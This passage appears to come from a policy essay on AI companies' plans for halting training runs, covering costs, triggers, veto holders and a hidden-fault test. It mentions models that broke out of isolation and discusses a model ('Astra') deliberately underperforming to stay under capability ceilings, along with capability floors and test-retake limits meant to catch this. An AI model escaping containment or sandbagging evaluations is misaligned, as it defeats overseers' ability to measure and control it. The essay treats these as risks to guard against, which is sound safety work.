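OpenAI deserves credit for the first row, which barely existed in June. Its August and September halts were better evidence than any drill because they cost money. But OpenAI began both halts only after its models had broken out of their isolation. A shortfall in alignment research might produce no such event, so a company that waits for one could fail to use its plan when it is needed.

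### What is worth doing on any view

Developers disagree about how hard alignment will be and how suddenly capabilities might jump, but several parts of the plan take so little effort that this disagreement hardly affects whether they are worth doing. A company can name the people who may stop a run, rehearse a halt, record its forecasts and run the hidden-fault test without giving up any of its lead. It can also decide in advance which work restarts first. In August, OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work into its more secure systems before other projects.

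Suppose these measures cost $50 million a year and would shorten a forced halt by two weeks. The earlier estimate that a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $20 billion works out to roughly $1.5 billion a week. Saving two weeks would therefore be worth about $3 billion, so the measures pay for themselves if the chance of a forced halt is above 1.7% a year. OpenAI had two forced halts in 2026. Even an executive who thinks catastrophe is impossible should want these measures, because they would get the company back to work sooner.

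The $12 billion reserve and the right to postpone computing deliveries are both expensive, and whether they are worth the money depends on how likely a long hold is. A company that never works this out is in effect assuming that a long hold won't happen.

### If the triggers are wrong or people game them

Any trigger written today will probably look crude in a year, as Anthropic's early requirements did, so triggers need frequent revision. A company still needs to have one, because otherwise it has to decide whether to stop just when stopping is most expensive. A reasonable compromise is to let the company change a trigger at any time but apply the change only from the next training run. A similar rule would have prevented Silicon Valley Bank's managers from getting around their risk limit.

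A company could also game the test without changing it, by retaking it with new faults until it passes. Suppose its methods find only 80% of hidden faults, which gives it about an 8% chance of passing on each attempt. Over ten attempts, it would have a 55% chance of passing at least once. Requiring two passes in a row, as the worked example does, lowers that to about 5%. Publishing the number of attempts would also help, since anyone could see how many a company needed to pass.

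The model may be harder to guard against than the company, because a model that did badly on purpose, as Astra could, would stay under every ceiling. The forecast should therefore also include a floor. If a large training run produces a model that is much worse at hacking than the company expected, the testers should find out why before anyone treats the low score as good news. A model that underperformed only slightly, or consistently from the start, could still score between the floor and the ceiling and go undetected.

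For that reason, the triggers should be a minimum. The company must stop when one is met, but the reviewers and the officer on duty should also be free to stop it on evidence the plan did not anticipate. OpenAI's vetoes already allow this for training runs, although the people who hold them are senior executives of the company that a delay would hurt.
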